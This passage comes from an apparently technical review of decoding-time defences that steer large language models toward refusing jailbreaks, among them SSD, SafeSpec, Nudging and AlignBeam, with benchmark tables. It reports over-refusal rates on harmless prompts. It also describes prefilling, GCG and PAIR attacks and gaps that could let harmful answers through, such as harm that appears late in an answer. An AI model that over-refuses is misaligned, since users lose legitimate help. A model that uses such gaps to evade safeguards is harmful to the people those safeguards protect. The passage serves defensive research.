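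P(v) = (1 − α) · p(v) + α · p′(v)

At strength 1 the large model drops out of the formula, leaving only the guard's probabilities. At SafeDecoding's strength of 3, the score is 3p′ − 2p, so a higher probability from the large model lowers a token's score. This does little harm when p′ comes from a near-copy of the large model, because 3p′ − 2p is then roughly p. But if p′ comes from a far weaker model, the system loses most of the large model's ability on every token it steers.

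Lowering the guard's strength preserves the large model's ability but gives up the protection against harmful answers. Suppose the large model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the guard gives "Sure" 0.1 and "Sorry" 0.9. At strength 0.3, "Sure" scores 0.66 and "Sorry" 0.34, so the model usually starts the harmful answer. At strength 0.8, the scores are 0.26 and 0.74, so it usually refuses. If the large model is instead solving an arithmetic problem and gives the correct digit 0.9, while the guard gives a wrong digit 0.9, the scores are the same. The strength that produces the refusal therefore also produces the wrong digit.

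The shared shortlist may also exclude the right next word before any mixing takes place, because a 1.1-billion-parameter model may rank that word far down its list.

In Wang, Zhu and Cheng's test, strong steering by the guard badly damaged the large model's arithmetic, while weak steering failed to protect the model when an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer. They concluded that the system needs to change how it chooses tokens during the answer, relying on the guard only when the request looks risky. They get their risk signal from a technique that developers already use to speed up text generation.

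### Speculative decoding

A large model normally needs one full pass through its network for every token. Much of the time in each pass is spent moving the model's weights through memory, not on arithmetic, so checking several tokens in one pass takes about as long as producing one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses this to speed up generation. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model evaluates all the guesses in a single pass. The system keeps the guesses before the first rejected one, replaces that one, and continues from there.

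The acceptance rule ensures that the output follows the large model's distribution exactly. Let p(v) be the large model's probability for a token v and q(v) the draft model's. The system keeps a drafted token with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(v) − q(v)), which favours tokens the draft model proposes too rarely.

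Suppose a safe large model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.2 and "Sorry" 0.8, while an unsafe draft model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The draft model proposes "Sure" 90% of the time, and the system keeps it in 0.2/0.9 of those cases, which is 20% of all cases. In another 70% of all cases, the system rejects "Sure" and replaces it with "Sorry", the only alternative. The draft model proposes "Sorry" itself in the remaining 10%, so the output is "Sure" 20% of the time and "Sorry" 80% of the time, which matches the large model's own probabilities.

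The same holds for any pair of models. A token is drafted and accepted with probability min(p, q) and chosen as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q). These always add up to p, the large model's own probability for that token. The draft model therefore affects how many guesses are accepted, and so the speed, but not the distribution of answers. The answers are equally safe whether the draft model is safe or unsafe.

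Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether this holds in real software, where a bug or a shortcut could let the draft model affect the output. He trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on human preference data with the labels reversed, so it learned to prefer the answers people had rejected. Its refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 93% to 2%. He then used it to draft for an unmodified 3-billion-parameter Llama model. All 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with the ordinary draft model.

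That is what the theory predicts for temperature zero, where the large model always takes its most probable token and a draft survives only if it matches. The test is narrower than the number of outputs suggests, because they came from 953 prompts run under several settings, and only some of the prompts were harmful. Kadadekar used one serving program and did not test random sampling, where a faulty acceptance rule would be harder to notice. He also compared speculative decoding using ordinary draft models with the large models working alone. About 9% of the outputs differed, which he attributes to arithmetic rounding, but only 10 of 2,859 received a different safety label. In the *SafeSpec* experiments, ordinary speculative decoding likewise changed the average attack success rate by no more than one percentage point on both large models.

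The guarantee disappears if the check is less strict. Some systems accept drafts that are only close to what the large model would have written, because this is faster. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six such methods in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. Qwen3-8B alone resisted 89.5% of their jailbreak prompts, and its 0.6-billion-parameter draft model resisted 19.5%. Averaged over the methods and a range of settings, the combination kept 78% of the large model's advantage over the draft model, so it resisted about 74% of the prompts. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, it kept 93% of the advantage, and the share of problems solved fell from 93% to about 90%. The larger loss in safety came mainly from accepting drafts for the first few tokens.

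A loose check on the draft model's tokens could also make the output safer if the draft model were safer than the large one. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) tunes the draft model to human preferences and changes the acceptance rule to match. In theory, the output then matches what the large model would write after ideal training on the same preferences. This assumes that the draft model has learned the preferences accurately, and a draft model tuned for one task may do badly on others.

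### How Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding works

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, or SSD, also uses a safe draft model, but it checks the drafts against a mixture of the draft model and the large model. The draft model has to be safe already, so Wang, Zhu and Cheng trained TinyLlama with a recipe from Qi and colleagues that teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. They left the large model unchanged. The two models need the same vocabulary but can come from different families.

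The guard drafts three tokens, and the large model evaluates them in one pass. At each position, the system combines the two models' probabilities with SafeDecoding's formula and picks a token from the result. If the pick matches the drafted token, the system moves on to the next drafted token. Otherwise, it keeps its pick, discards the remaining drafted tokens, and has the guard draft again from the new text.

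After every seven tokens, the system calculates the share that matched, called the match ratio. On a harmless request, both models produce helpful answers, so their tokens often match. On a jailbreak, the large model may start to comply while the guard drafts a refusal, and the ratio falls. In the researchers' tests, average match ratios were clearly higher on GSM8K problems than on harmful requests, especially near the start of the answer.

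The system begins with the intersection rule, which is meant for ordinary requests. It builds a shortlist of tokens that both models rank highly, as SafeDecoding does, and mixes the two models' predictions for those tokens at a low strength, 0.3 for the Llama2 models. If none of the large model's top few tokens is on the shortlist, the system uses the large model's top ten instead. This keeps the guard from removing a word simply because the guard is too weak to predict that word.

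If the match ratio is low, the system switches to the union rule. The shortlist then contains each model's top ten tokens, and the strength rises to 0.8. A refusal token with a probability of 0.001 in the large model and 0.6 in the guard would probably be missing from a shared shortlist. Under the union rule, it is included with a score of about 0.48, which is usually high enough for it to be chosen. Vicuna has less safety training, so its two strengths are set higher, at 0.45 and 2.

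Here is how the first seven tokens of an answer to a harmful request might go:

| Position | Guard drafts | System writes | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I" | "Sure" | no |
| 2 | "," | "," | yes |
| 3 | "but" | "here" | no |
| 4 | "is" | "is" | yes |
| 5 | "why" | "how" | no |
| 6 | "to" | "to" | yes |
| 7 | "get" | "make" | no |

Three matches out of seven give a ratio of 0.43, which is below the starting threshold of 0.6, so the system switches to the union rule for the next seven tokens. Four matches (0.57) would also have caused a switch, but five (0.71) would not. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has this comparison backwards.

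The system has already written "Sure, here is how to make" by the time it switches, so the guard needs its special training. A small model that refuses only at the start of an answer would probably continue from those words as readily as the large model.

The threshold also drops by 0.1 each time the system keeps the same rule, because the two models tend to agree more as the text gets longer. After one group of seven tokens without a switch, four matches are enough to stay with the intersection rule, and after two groups, three are enough. After six groups, or 42 tokens, the threshold reaches zero, and low agreement can hardly trigger the union rule. An answer that begins harmlessly and turns harmful in its second paragraph could therefore get past SSD, much as it could get past SecDecoding, though the researchers did not test this.

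### When the attacker writes the opening

Their main test was a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. This is only possible where the attacker can write part of the model's answer, but it directly tests whether a model can recover from a harmful start. The test used 330 harmful requests, each with the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer, and a large judge model rated the results from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column shows what happened when the researchers trained the large model itself the same way as the guard.

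| Large model | Tokens supplied | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD | Fine-tuned large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 10 | 33.0% | 33.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama2-7b | 40 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama2-13b | 10 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 3.3% | not tested |
| Llama2-13b | 40 | 27.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% | not tested |
| Vicuna | 10 | 68.2% | 64.6% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Vicuna | 40 | 65.8% | 65.2% | 14.6% | 25.5% |
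| Llama3.1-8b | 10 | 46.7% | not tested | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Llama3.1-8b | 40 | 50.2% | not tested | 4.7% | 2.4% |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference. Its guard had learned to refuse at the start of an answer, and here the start was already written. SSD prevented most of the harmful answers on all four models, so a 1.1-billion-parameter guard can give a larger model a kind of safety it lacks.

SSD and fine-tuning are closer in some tests than they first appear. On Llama2-7b with 40 tokens supplied, the two methods differed by one answer out of 330, and SSD's answers were more harmful on average, rated 1.85 compared with 1.54. SSD did clearly better on Vicuna, but that may be because fine-tuning worked badly on that model, which had little safety training to build on.

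But on Vicuna, SSD was less effective than SafeDecoding or fine-tuning against ordinary jailbreaks, where the attacker controls only the prompt. SSD cut the success rate of GCG from 86% to 10%. It cut the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, from 80% to 18%. SafeDecoding cut the two rates to 0% and 4%, and fine-tuning cut them to 0% and 2%. Wang, Zhu and Cheng call SSD's performance here slightly worse and suggest as a reason that TinyLlama and Vicuna have different conversational styles. But the gap between 18% and 4% is large, even with only 50 prompts per attack.

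The timing of the steering may explain some of it. SafeDecoding steers hardest on the first two tokens, where a prompt-based jailbreak is easiest to stop, while SSD always writes its first seven tokens under the weaker intersection rule. Another experiment in the paper, on Llama2-7b, fits this explanation. Doubling the strength of the intersection rule from 0.3 to 0.6 reduced GCG's success from 6% to 2%, a difference of only two prompts out of 50. It also raised the success of prefilling with 20 tokens from 5.8% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute this increase to stronger mixing producing more matches, which makes the match ratio a poorer warning sign.

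### What the guard costs in ability

SSD hardly increased over-refusal on Llama2-7b. As scored by a judge model, Llama2-7b refused 20.0% of harmless XSTest prompts without steering and 20.8% with SSD, compared with 28.4% with SafeDecoding and 29.6% after fine-tuning. When refusals are counted by keyword matching instead, SSD's rate is 30.4% and SafeDecoding's rises to 65.6%, probably because many of SafeDecoding's answers open with a refusal phrase and then help anyway. The researchers ran this test only on Llama2-7b, which already refuses a fifth of the harmless prompts on its own.

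Arithmetic suffered more. These are the GSM8K scores:

| Large model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD | Fine-tuned large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 15.9% | 14.6% | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama2-13b | 32.3% | 31.5% | 26.5% | not tested |
| Vicuna | 24.6% | 15.5% | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| Llama3.1-8b | 81.8% | not tested | 75.2% | 10.3% |

Wang, Zhu and Cheng say that SSD leaves the models' usefulness "largely intact". That is fair for general answer quality, since the Llama2 and Vicuna models lost less than 4% on every measure in Just-Eval, but less fair for arithmetic, where Llama2-13b lost almost a fifth of its score. The match ratio may be part of the cause. TinyLlama is very poor at GSM8K, so it will often draft a wrong number, and the system treats that mismatch like a disagreement about safety. Too many mismatches trigger the union rule, which gives the weaker model more control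 over the calculation. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

The newest model in the tests, Llama3.1-8b, had a guard from its own generation, Llama3.2-1b. With SSD, it lost 6.6 points on GSM8K, and its Just-Eval helpfulness rating fell from 4.23 to 3.93, a bigger drop than on the older models. Fine-tuning did far more damage, cutting the GSM8K score from 81.8% to 10.3%. A loss that large suggests that the training settings did not suit the model, so the result is little help in estimating how much careful fine-tuning would lower the score. It also makes SSD look better by comparison.

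These large models are all small and old by current standards. Llama2 and Vicuna date from 2023 and Llama3.1 from 2024, and the largest model has 13 billion parameters because the researchers lacked the hardware to run Llama2-70B. A single guard is difficult to use because of the gap in ability between the large model and a 1-billion-parameter guard, and a larger model would widen that gap.

### Redrafting whole steps

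*SafeSpec*, which includes tests on much bigger models, has a small model draft a whole step of the answer, roughly a paragraph, instead of a few tokens. A large model scores the step's quality from 0 to 9, and a small classifier attached to the large model estimates from that model's internal state whether the text so far is safe. If the step is safe but scores below 9, the large model rewrites it.

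If the step looks unsafe, the system deletes it and inserts a sentence telling the model to check whether the text is harmful and to refuse if it is. The small model then drafts 20 alternatives, and the system keeps the one that the classifier rates safest. The safety judgment therefore comes from the large model's side, and the draft model, unlike SSD's, needs no safety training.

Average attack success across the seven jailbreaks fell from 65% to 7% on Qwen3-32B and from 51% to 7% on the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Refusals on XSTest rose to 10% and 12%, respectively. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 98% to 96% on GSM8K and from 58% to 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The DeepSeek model's GSM8K score fell more, from 98% to 90%.

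Xu, Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the inserted sentence, attacks succeeded 44% to 45% of the time, even though the small model still drafted 20 alternatives, so choosing among many drafts did little by itself. When the system refused as soon as the classifier flagged a step, attack success fell to 1% on Qwen3-32B and 2% on the DeepSeek model, but the models then refused 73% and 64% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The classifier raises many false alarms, and redrafting lets the model answer most of the harmless requests it flags.

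## Steering across model families, tested against output filters

DExperts, SecDecoding and SSD all combine two models' predictions token by token, so both models need the same vocabulary. The guard therefore usually has to come from the same family as the large model, and some families have no small, safe model. This is a particular problem for specialist models, which developers make by training a general model further on text such as medical or financial documents. That training tends to weaken the model's refusals even when the text is harmless.

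### Why the vocabularies have to match

Adding the logits of two unrelated models entry by entry would mix scores for different pieces of text. For example, entry 4,191 stands for " wor" in OLMo2-1B, a small open model, but can stand for different text in another model.

Matching vocabulary entries by their text solves only part of the problem, because models also split words in different places. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after "Hello", OLMo2-1B gives the single token " world" a probability of 3%. If the text ends in " wor", the model gives "ld" a probability of only 0.05%, because its training data never split the word there. Making one model use another's tokens can therefore lead it to give an ordinary word a very low probability.

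ByteSampler solves this by making each model predict the next byte, which in English is usually one letter. It calculates each byte's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that would continue the text with that byte. Every model then uses the same short list of bytes, so their predictions can be subtracted from one another again. The researchers repeated proxy tuning this way, steering Llama-3.1-8B with the difference between a tuned and an untuned OLMo2-1B. Its score on GSM8K arithmetic problems rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, above the 51.9% that the tuned OLMo2-1B reached alone. They tested this setup on instructions, arithmetic and general knowledge, but not on refusals, and writing byte by byte is slower.

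*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes another way around the problem, retraining one model to use another's vocabulary. The researchers moved Gemma and Llama models to the Qwen vocabulary and then combined their predictions with those of a Qwen model. But a developer who can retrain the large model could also train it to refuse.

### Nudging: borrowing one word at a time

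*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) lets the large model write by itself as long as its most likely next token has a probability above a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. When the probability falls below that, a small model trained to follow instructions writes the next word, and the large model continues from there. The models exchange whole words instead of adding scores, so it doesn't matter how each one divides words into tokens.

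The method relies on a finding by Fei and colleagues, who compared large models before and after instruction training. The two versions disagreed mostly where the original model was unsure. In one comparison, its top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the places where training had made a clear difference. The small model mostly supplies openings and connecting words, such as "Great" or "Here", and the large model supplies the facts and reasoning.

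The table gives average scores on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge. The small models have between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

| Large model | Untuned large model | Small tuned model | Both, with Nudging | Tuned large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7b | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most of these tests, only about a tenth of the tokens came from the small model. Nudging also worked across model families. With words from Llama-2-7b-chat, Gemma-2-27b solved 65.3% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 6.7% by itself and 25.5% for the small Llama model. Gemma's low score by itself was probably due more to an untuned model's failure to follow the instructions than to poor arithmetic.

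There is less evidence on safety. GPT-4o rated the nudged models' answers to the safety prompts in a general benchmark much safer than the untuned models' answers, but Fei and colleagues were mainly interested in whether models follow instructions. The trigger is a serious weakness for a guard, because the small model never takes over when the large model is confident about its next harmful word. Gan, Li and Luo make this objection in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), and add that specialist models are likely to be confident about harmful answers in their own field. When they applied Nudging to a model specialised in programming, the share of insecure code fell only from 18% to 17%.

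The choice of small model also matters a lot. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tried Nudging on nine models. Gemma-2-9b scored 0.90 on XSTest with words from a small Llama model, but 0.47 with words from a small Qwen model. On a smaller sample in the same paper, these pairs scored 0.10 and 0.02, so their order is more reliable than the scores themselves. The error margins are also consistent with a test on only XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. If so, the scores would mostly show how well each pair answered safe questions.

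The researchers found no link between how well a pair worked and how much the two models' likely next tokens overlapped. The best warning sign was the share of tokens the small model wrote. Pairs in which it wrote more than about a fifth tended to do worse, possibly because a badly chosen word leaves the large model even less certain about the next one. The researchers' own method, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities at uncertain positions, giving more weight to the more confident model. In the full tests, it improved on Nudging by at most 0.02, which is within the margin of error.

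BlendIn also shows that a guard from another family can make a model much less accurate. When Gan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to steer Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. With Llama, Gemma and Mistral models as guards, accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.5%. Of the wrong answers under the Qwen guard, 85% contained the correct number, which a reader might well have found. But the guard had lowered the probability of the token that ends an answer, so the text ran on and the scoring program picked up a later number. The failure was hard to predict, because the Llama and Gemma guards suppressed the ending about as often and did little harm.

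### AlignBeam: translating the guard's tokens

AlignBeam, the system from Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, steers at each of the first few tokens, however confident the large model is. The guard in the main tests is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary safety training. It also gets a two-line safety instruction before it predicts anything.

At each step, the system takes the guard's 50 most likely tokens, turns each one into text, and splits that text again using the large model's vocabulary. Suppose "Sorry" is entry 500 in the guard's vocabulary and entry 9,000 in the large model's. The system looks up entry 500, gets the text "Sorry", and finds that the large model also has it as a single token, entry 9,000. It then mixes the two probabilities as SafeDecoding does:

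f = α · p(guard) + (1 − α) · p(large)

Here p(guard) comes from the guard's entry 500, p(large) comes from the large model's entry 9,000, and α is normally 0.5. After scoring all the tokens it could translate, the system rescales the scores to sum to one.

When the guard and the large model come from different families, about 12% of the guard's tokens have no single equivalent in the large model's vocabulary. Chawla and colleagues tried three rules for these tokens. "Drop", the default, leaves the token out. "First" keeps only the first piece the token splits into. "Exact" keeps only tokens that match one to one. This seems to be the same rule as "Drop", and the two gave almost identical results.

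Here is the calculation with invented probabilities, leaving out the other 46 tokens on the guard's list and assuming that "Unfortunately" is two tokens in the large model's vocabulary:

| Text | Guard | Large model | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.310 | 0.50 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.155 | 0.25 |
| "I" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.24 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.15 | no single token | dropped | 0 |

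Under "First", the guard's 0.15 would go to the piece "Un" instead. If the large model gave "Un" a probability of 0.01, the final probability of "Un" would be about 0.12.

A token outside the guard's top 50 gets no score, even if the large model ranks it first. So during these steps, the large model can only select tokens to which a much smaller model assigns high probability. This would be a serious problem in the middle of a medical explanation, but it matters less in the first six tokens.

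The system works in three phases:

1. It mixes the two models' predictions for the first token and keeps the three most likely tokens as separate openings. In the example, these are "Sorry", "Sure" and "I".
2. It extends each opening to six tokens, always taking the most likely token from the mixture.
3. The large model finishes all three answers alone. A judge model scores each one for harm from 1 to 5, and the system returns the safest.

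The judge is the same Qwen model as the guard. If an opening contains a standard refusal, the system limits the rest of that answer to 26 tokens, because an untuned model tends to produce nonsense after refusing. This limit probably helps with safety too, since it leaves the model few tokens in which to comply after refusing. Writing and judging three answers makes the system about five times slower than the large model alone.

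### Results on five large models

Chawla and colleagues tested three specialist models and two general models without instruction training. Only Qwen3-8B-Base shares the guard's vocabulary. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused before and after steering, counted using the list of 22 refusal phrases.

| Large model | AdvBench | HarmBench-Standard | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
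| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% → 94.4% | 15.0% → 79.6% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2% → 91.7% | 16.8% → 78.4% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.2% → 80.6% | 12.6% → 63.5% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9% → 95.8% | 61.7% → 80.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |
| Average | 38.1% → 91.5% | 25.9% → 76.4% | 19.5% → 21.0% |

Translation clearly works on plain harmful requests. The four models from other families, except DeepSeek-Math, ended up close to the one with a shared vocabulary. DeepSeek-Math kept refusing and then answering anyway when the system steered only six tokens, so the researchers steered 20. Results were similar for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 16.4% to 87.3%.

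Most of the gain comes from the first three mixed tokens, and steering for much longer makes the model refuse more harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering 20 tokens instead of three raised AdvBench refusals by less than five percentage points, but raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, from 22.7% to 32.4%.

Steering barely helped on WildJailbreak, whose longer prompts disguise the request. The benchmark's own judge model rated 31% of the steered answers as safe, compared with 27% before steering. On Finance-Llama3-8B, refusals dropped, and the full results show that the share of answers judged safe also fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%. This contradicts Chawla and colleagues' explanation that the content became safer and that refusals dropped because the phrase list misses politer wording.

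The researchers say the results are weak because the harm in these prompts comes out after the steered tokens. But DeepSeek-Math did no better with 20 steered tokens than the other models did with six. Perhaps the guard doesn't recognise many of the disguised requests. Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already has safety training, the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. For a version of that model further trained on wealth management, it fell from 81.4% to 62.9%. A weak guard can therefore make a safer model less safe, so a developer would need to check how the guard handles disguised requests before using it.

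### AlignBeam against Llama Guard

Chawla and colleagues also compared AlignBeam with Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. They used it once to check the user's prompt and once to check the finished answer. They also tested two simpler methods, a safety instruction in the prompt and a fixed opening that the large model had to continue ("I cannot comply with that request because..."). All the methods protected the same untuned Llama-3.1-8B. The first four columns show refusals of harmful requests, where higher is better, and the last two show refusals of harmless ones, where lower is better.

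| Method | HarmBench-Standard | HarmBench-Contextual | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.0% | 8.1% | 17.5% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Safety instruction | 10.2% | 8.1% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 10.0% |
| Fixed opening | 82.0% | 85.5% | 97.7% | 63.0% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 98.2% | 95.2% | 99.4% | 85.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% |
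| Llama Guard on answers | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 83.4% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| AlignBeam | 79.6% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 61.4% | 22.3% | 26.0% |

The researchers say that AlignBeam "matches LlamaGuard on adversarial safety" with less over-refusal. The table supports the claim about over-refusal but not the one about safety. AlignBeam did not refuse 34 of the 167 HarmBench-Standard requests, compared with three for each filter. It refused about 190 of the 855 OR-Bench-Hard prompts, compared with about 295 for the filters. Which is better depends on how a developer weighs a harmful answer against an unnecessary refusal. The comparison includes only one setting for each filter, so it can't show whether a more lenient filter would have beaten AlignBeam on both measures.

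The phrase list makes AlignBeam look less safe than it is. Filters typically return a stock refusal, which is easy to match, whereas a steered model may word its refusals differently. According to the HarmBench judge, AlignBeam gave 14 harmful answers on HarmBench-Standard, compared with one or two for the filters, a much smaller gap than with the phrase list.

The same phrase list would miss politely worded refusals of harmless requests, so AlignBeam's over-refusal may be higher than 22% to 26%. The size of this error depends on the guard. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the guard, the judge rated 99.6% of the AdvBench answers as safe, but the phrase list matched only 7.1% as refusals. The judge's scores for harmless prompts don't help estimate over-refusal, because they put correct behaviour on OR-Bench-Hard at 6.2% for AlignBeam and 1.5% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which looks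 like a scoring error.

The harmless prompts are also unusually difficult, because the Hard set of *OR-Bench* (2024) contains only prompts that at least three large models had refused. Ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals with any of these methods.

The comparison leaves out XSTest, where AlignBeam raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 40.0%. Chawla and colleagues count all of these refusals as over-refusal, but the rate covers all 450 prompts in *XSTest* (2023), including the 200 unsafe ones. A 40.0% rate is 180 refusals, so in principle all of them could have been correct refusals of unsafe prompts. The share of harmless prompts among those 180 would show how much was over-refusal. The figure is even harder to interpret because another run with the same listed settings gave 24.4%.

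### How much of this comes from the guard?

The fixed opening did slightly better than AlignBeam on all four sets of harmful requests and slightly worse on the harmless sets, by 12 prompts out of 855 and three out of 100. The judge's ratings on the harmful requests are also close, except on HarmBench-Contextual, where the fixed opening scored 88.7% and AlignBeam 80.7%. On this model, AlignBeam's second model and translation step improved safety about as much as a single fixed sentence did.

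A guard should still have an advantage on harmless requests, because it can let the large model answer normally, while a fixed refusal opening puts a refusal at the start of every answer. The reported over-refusal rates don't test this fairly. "I cannot" is on the list of refusal phrases, so every answer with the fixed opening should count as a refusal, yet the reported rate on OR-Bench-Hard is 23.7%. Presumably the opening was excluded from scoring, although a user would see it every time.

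Chawla and colleagues also replaced the guard with the untuned version of the same Qwen model, which has had no safety training. Llama-3.1-8B then refused 69.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 17.5% without steering and 94.4% with the normal guard. Across four sets of harmful requests, the untuned guard produced 43% to 67% of the normal guard's gain. They conclude that roughly half of the improvement comes from searching among several candidate answers.

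Their other results make this unlikely. Using three candidates but no mixed tokens raised AdvBench refusals only to 30.4%. Removing the judge, so that the system returned the candidate with the highest mixed score, raised refusals from 94.4% to 97.9%. A better explanation may be that the untuned guard itself favours refusals, since Qwen3-8B-Base, a related model also released without instruction training, refuses 91.9% of AdvBench requests by itself. If so, the untuned guard is a poor control for measuring the effect of candidate search alone.

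The judge does seem to reduce refusals on XSTest, which rose from 40.0% to 46.4% without it. A better guard may help more. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the large model, a 0.5-billion-parameter guard refused 62.8% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, while a 7-billion-parameter one refused 41.1% and also caught more harmful requests. The researchers credit better calibration rather than size, but the two guards differ in both, so the improvement may depend on a larger guard, which would be a problem for a method that relies on small ones.

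### Does the large model keep its abilities?

Chawla and colleagues report that steering lowered scores by only 0.4 percentage points on each of two tests. DeepSeek-Math went from 77.0% to 76.6% on GSM8K, and MedLlama went from 13.1% to 12.7% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The MedQA result is no evidence that the model keeps its medical knowledge, because its score was already below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing among four or five options. Whether the model lacks the knowledge or the scoring misses its answers, a score that low leaves little room to detect a loss.

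The GSM8K score is more believable, but both tests used a different version of the system from the safety tests. That version produced a single answer with no judge, and its guard had an instruction encouraging it to be permissive. The results show that AlignBeam can leave arithmetic almost unchanged when its settings favour helpfulness, but neither test measured how much ability the large model loses at the settings that made it refuse 91.5% of AdvBench requests.

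## Choosing tokens by the predicted safety of the finished answer

AlignBeam, like most of the earlier systems, steers towards tokens that a safer model would be likely to write. A guard can instead learn to estimate, before the large model chooses a token such as "Sure", how likely the finished answer is to be safe if it begins that way. Such a guard doesn't have to write text, so it can be very small.

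### The value function

Given a prompt x and the text so far y, the guard tries to predict the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the large model writes the rest alone. This probability, V(x, y), is called the value function, a term from reinforcement learning.

In principle, a developer could measure a token's value, meaning the probability that the finished answer will be safe, by having the large model complete the same opening 1,000 times. If the opening is "Sure" and 200 of the answers are safe, the value of "Sure" is 0.2. Doing this for every candidate token would be far too slow, so the guard learns to predict the value.

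Suppose that in the three-token example, "Sure" has a value of 0.2, "Sorry" 0.98 and "The" 0.7. The large model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so the value before the first token is the weighted average, 0.406. This means about 41% of unsteered answers to this request would be safe. At every later step, the current value is likewise the weighted average of the values after each possible next token.

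### Trading safety against change

Always taking the token with the highest value would be a bad rule. On a harmless question, a refusal might have a value of 0.999 and a helpful opening 0.995, and the system would refuse. It therefore has to weigh safety against how far it moves the large model's probabilities. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )

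Here p(v) is the large model's probability for token v, and q(v) is the steered one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as q favours tokens that p makes unlikely. The system looks for the q that maximises

λ · Σ q(v) · V(v) − KL(q‖p)

The sum is the expected value after the next token. The steering strength λ sets how much change a gain in safety is worth. The solution is

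q(v) = p(v) · exp(λ · V(v)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the right-hand side g(v). Its logarithm is log p(v) + λ·V(v) − log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into log Z − KL(q‖g). Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best choice of q is therefore g.

This rule adds λ·V(v) to each logit. At λ = 2, the example's probabilities become about 0.36 for "Sure", 0.49 for "Sorry" and 0.14 for "The". Because values lie between 0 and 1, the rule can't change the odds between two tokens by more than a factor of e^λ, which is about 7.4 when λ = 2. The rule would therefore have little effect on a jailbroken model that gives "Sure" a probability of 99.9%.

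Training on human preferences uses the same objective for whole answers, but Z then sums over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves the result for single tokens, where Z sums over only the vocabulary. It notes that this problem is more restrictive than optimising the whole answer.

### Learning the value from finished answers

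The method for training the guard predates jailbreaks. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) started with texts labeled by whether they had some trait, such as formality. It cut each text after its first token, its second token and so on, and gave every prefix the label of the full text. If the trait is safety and 20% of the answers that begin with "Sure" are safe, the guard minimizes its error by predicting 0.2 after "Sure".

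FUDGE then multiplies each token's probability by the predicted value, rather than by an exponential. By Bayes' rule, this gives the same probabilities as generating many texts and keeping only those with the trait. In the example, the probabilities become 0.34 for "Sure", 0.48 for "Sorry" and 0.17 for "The".

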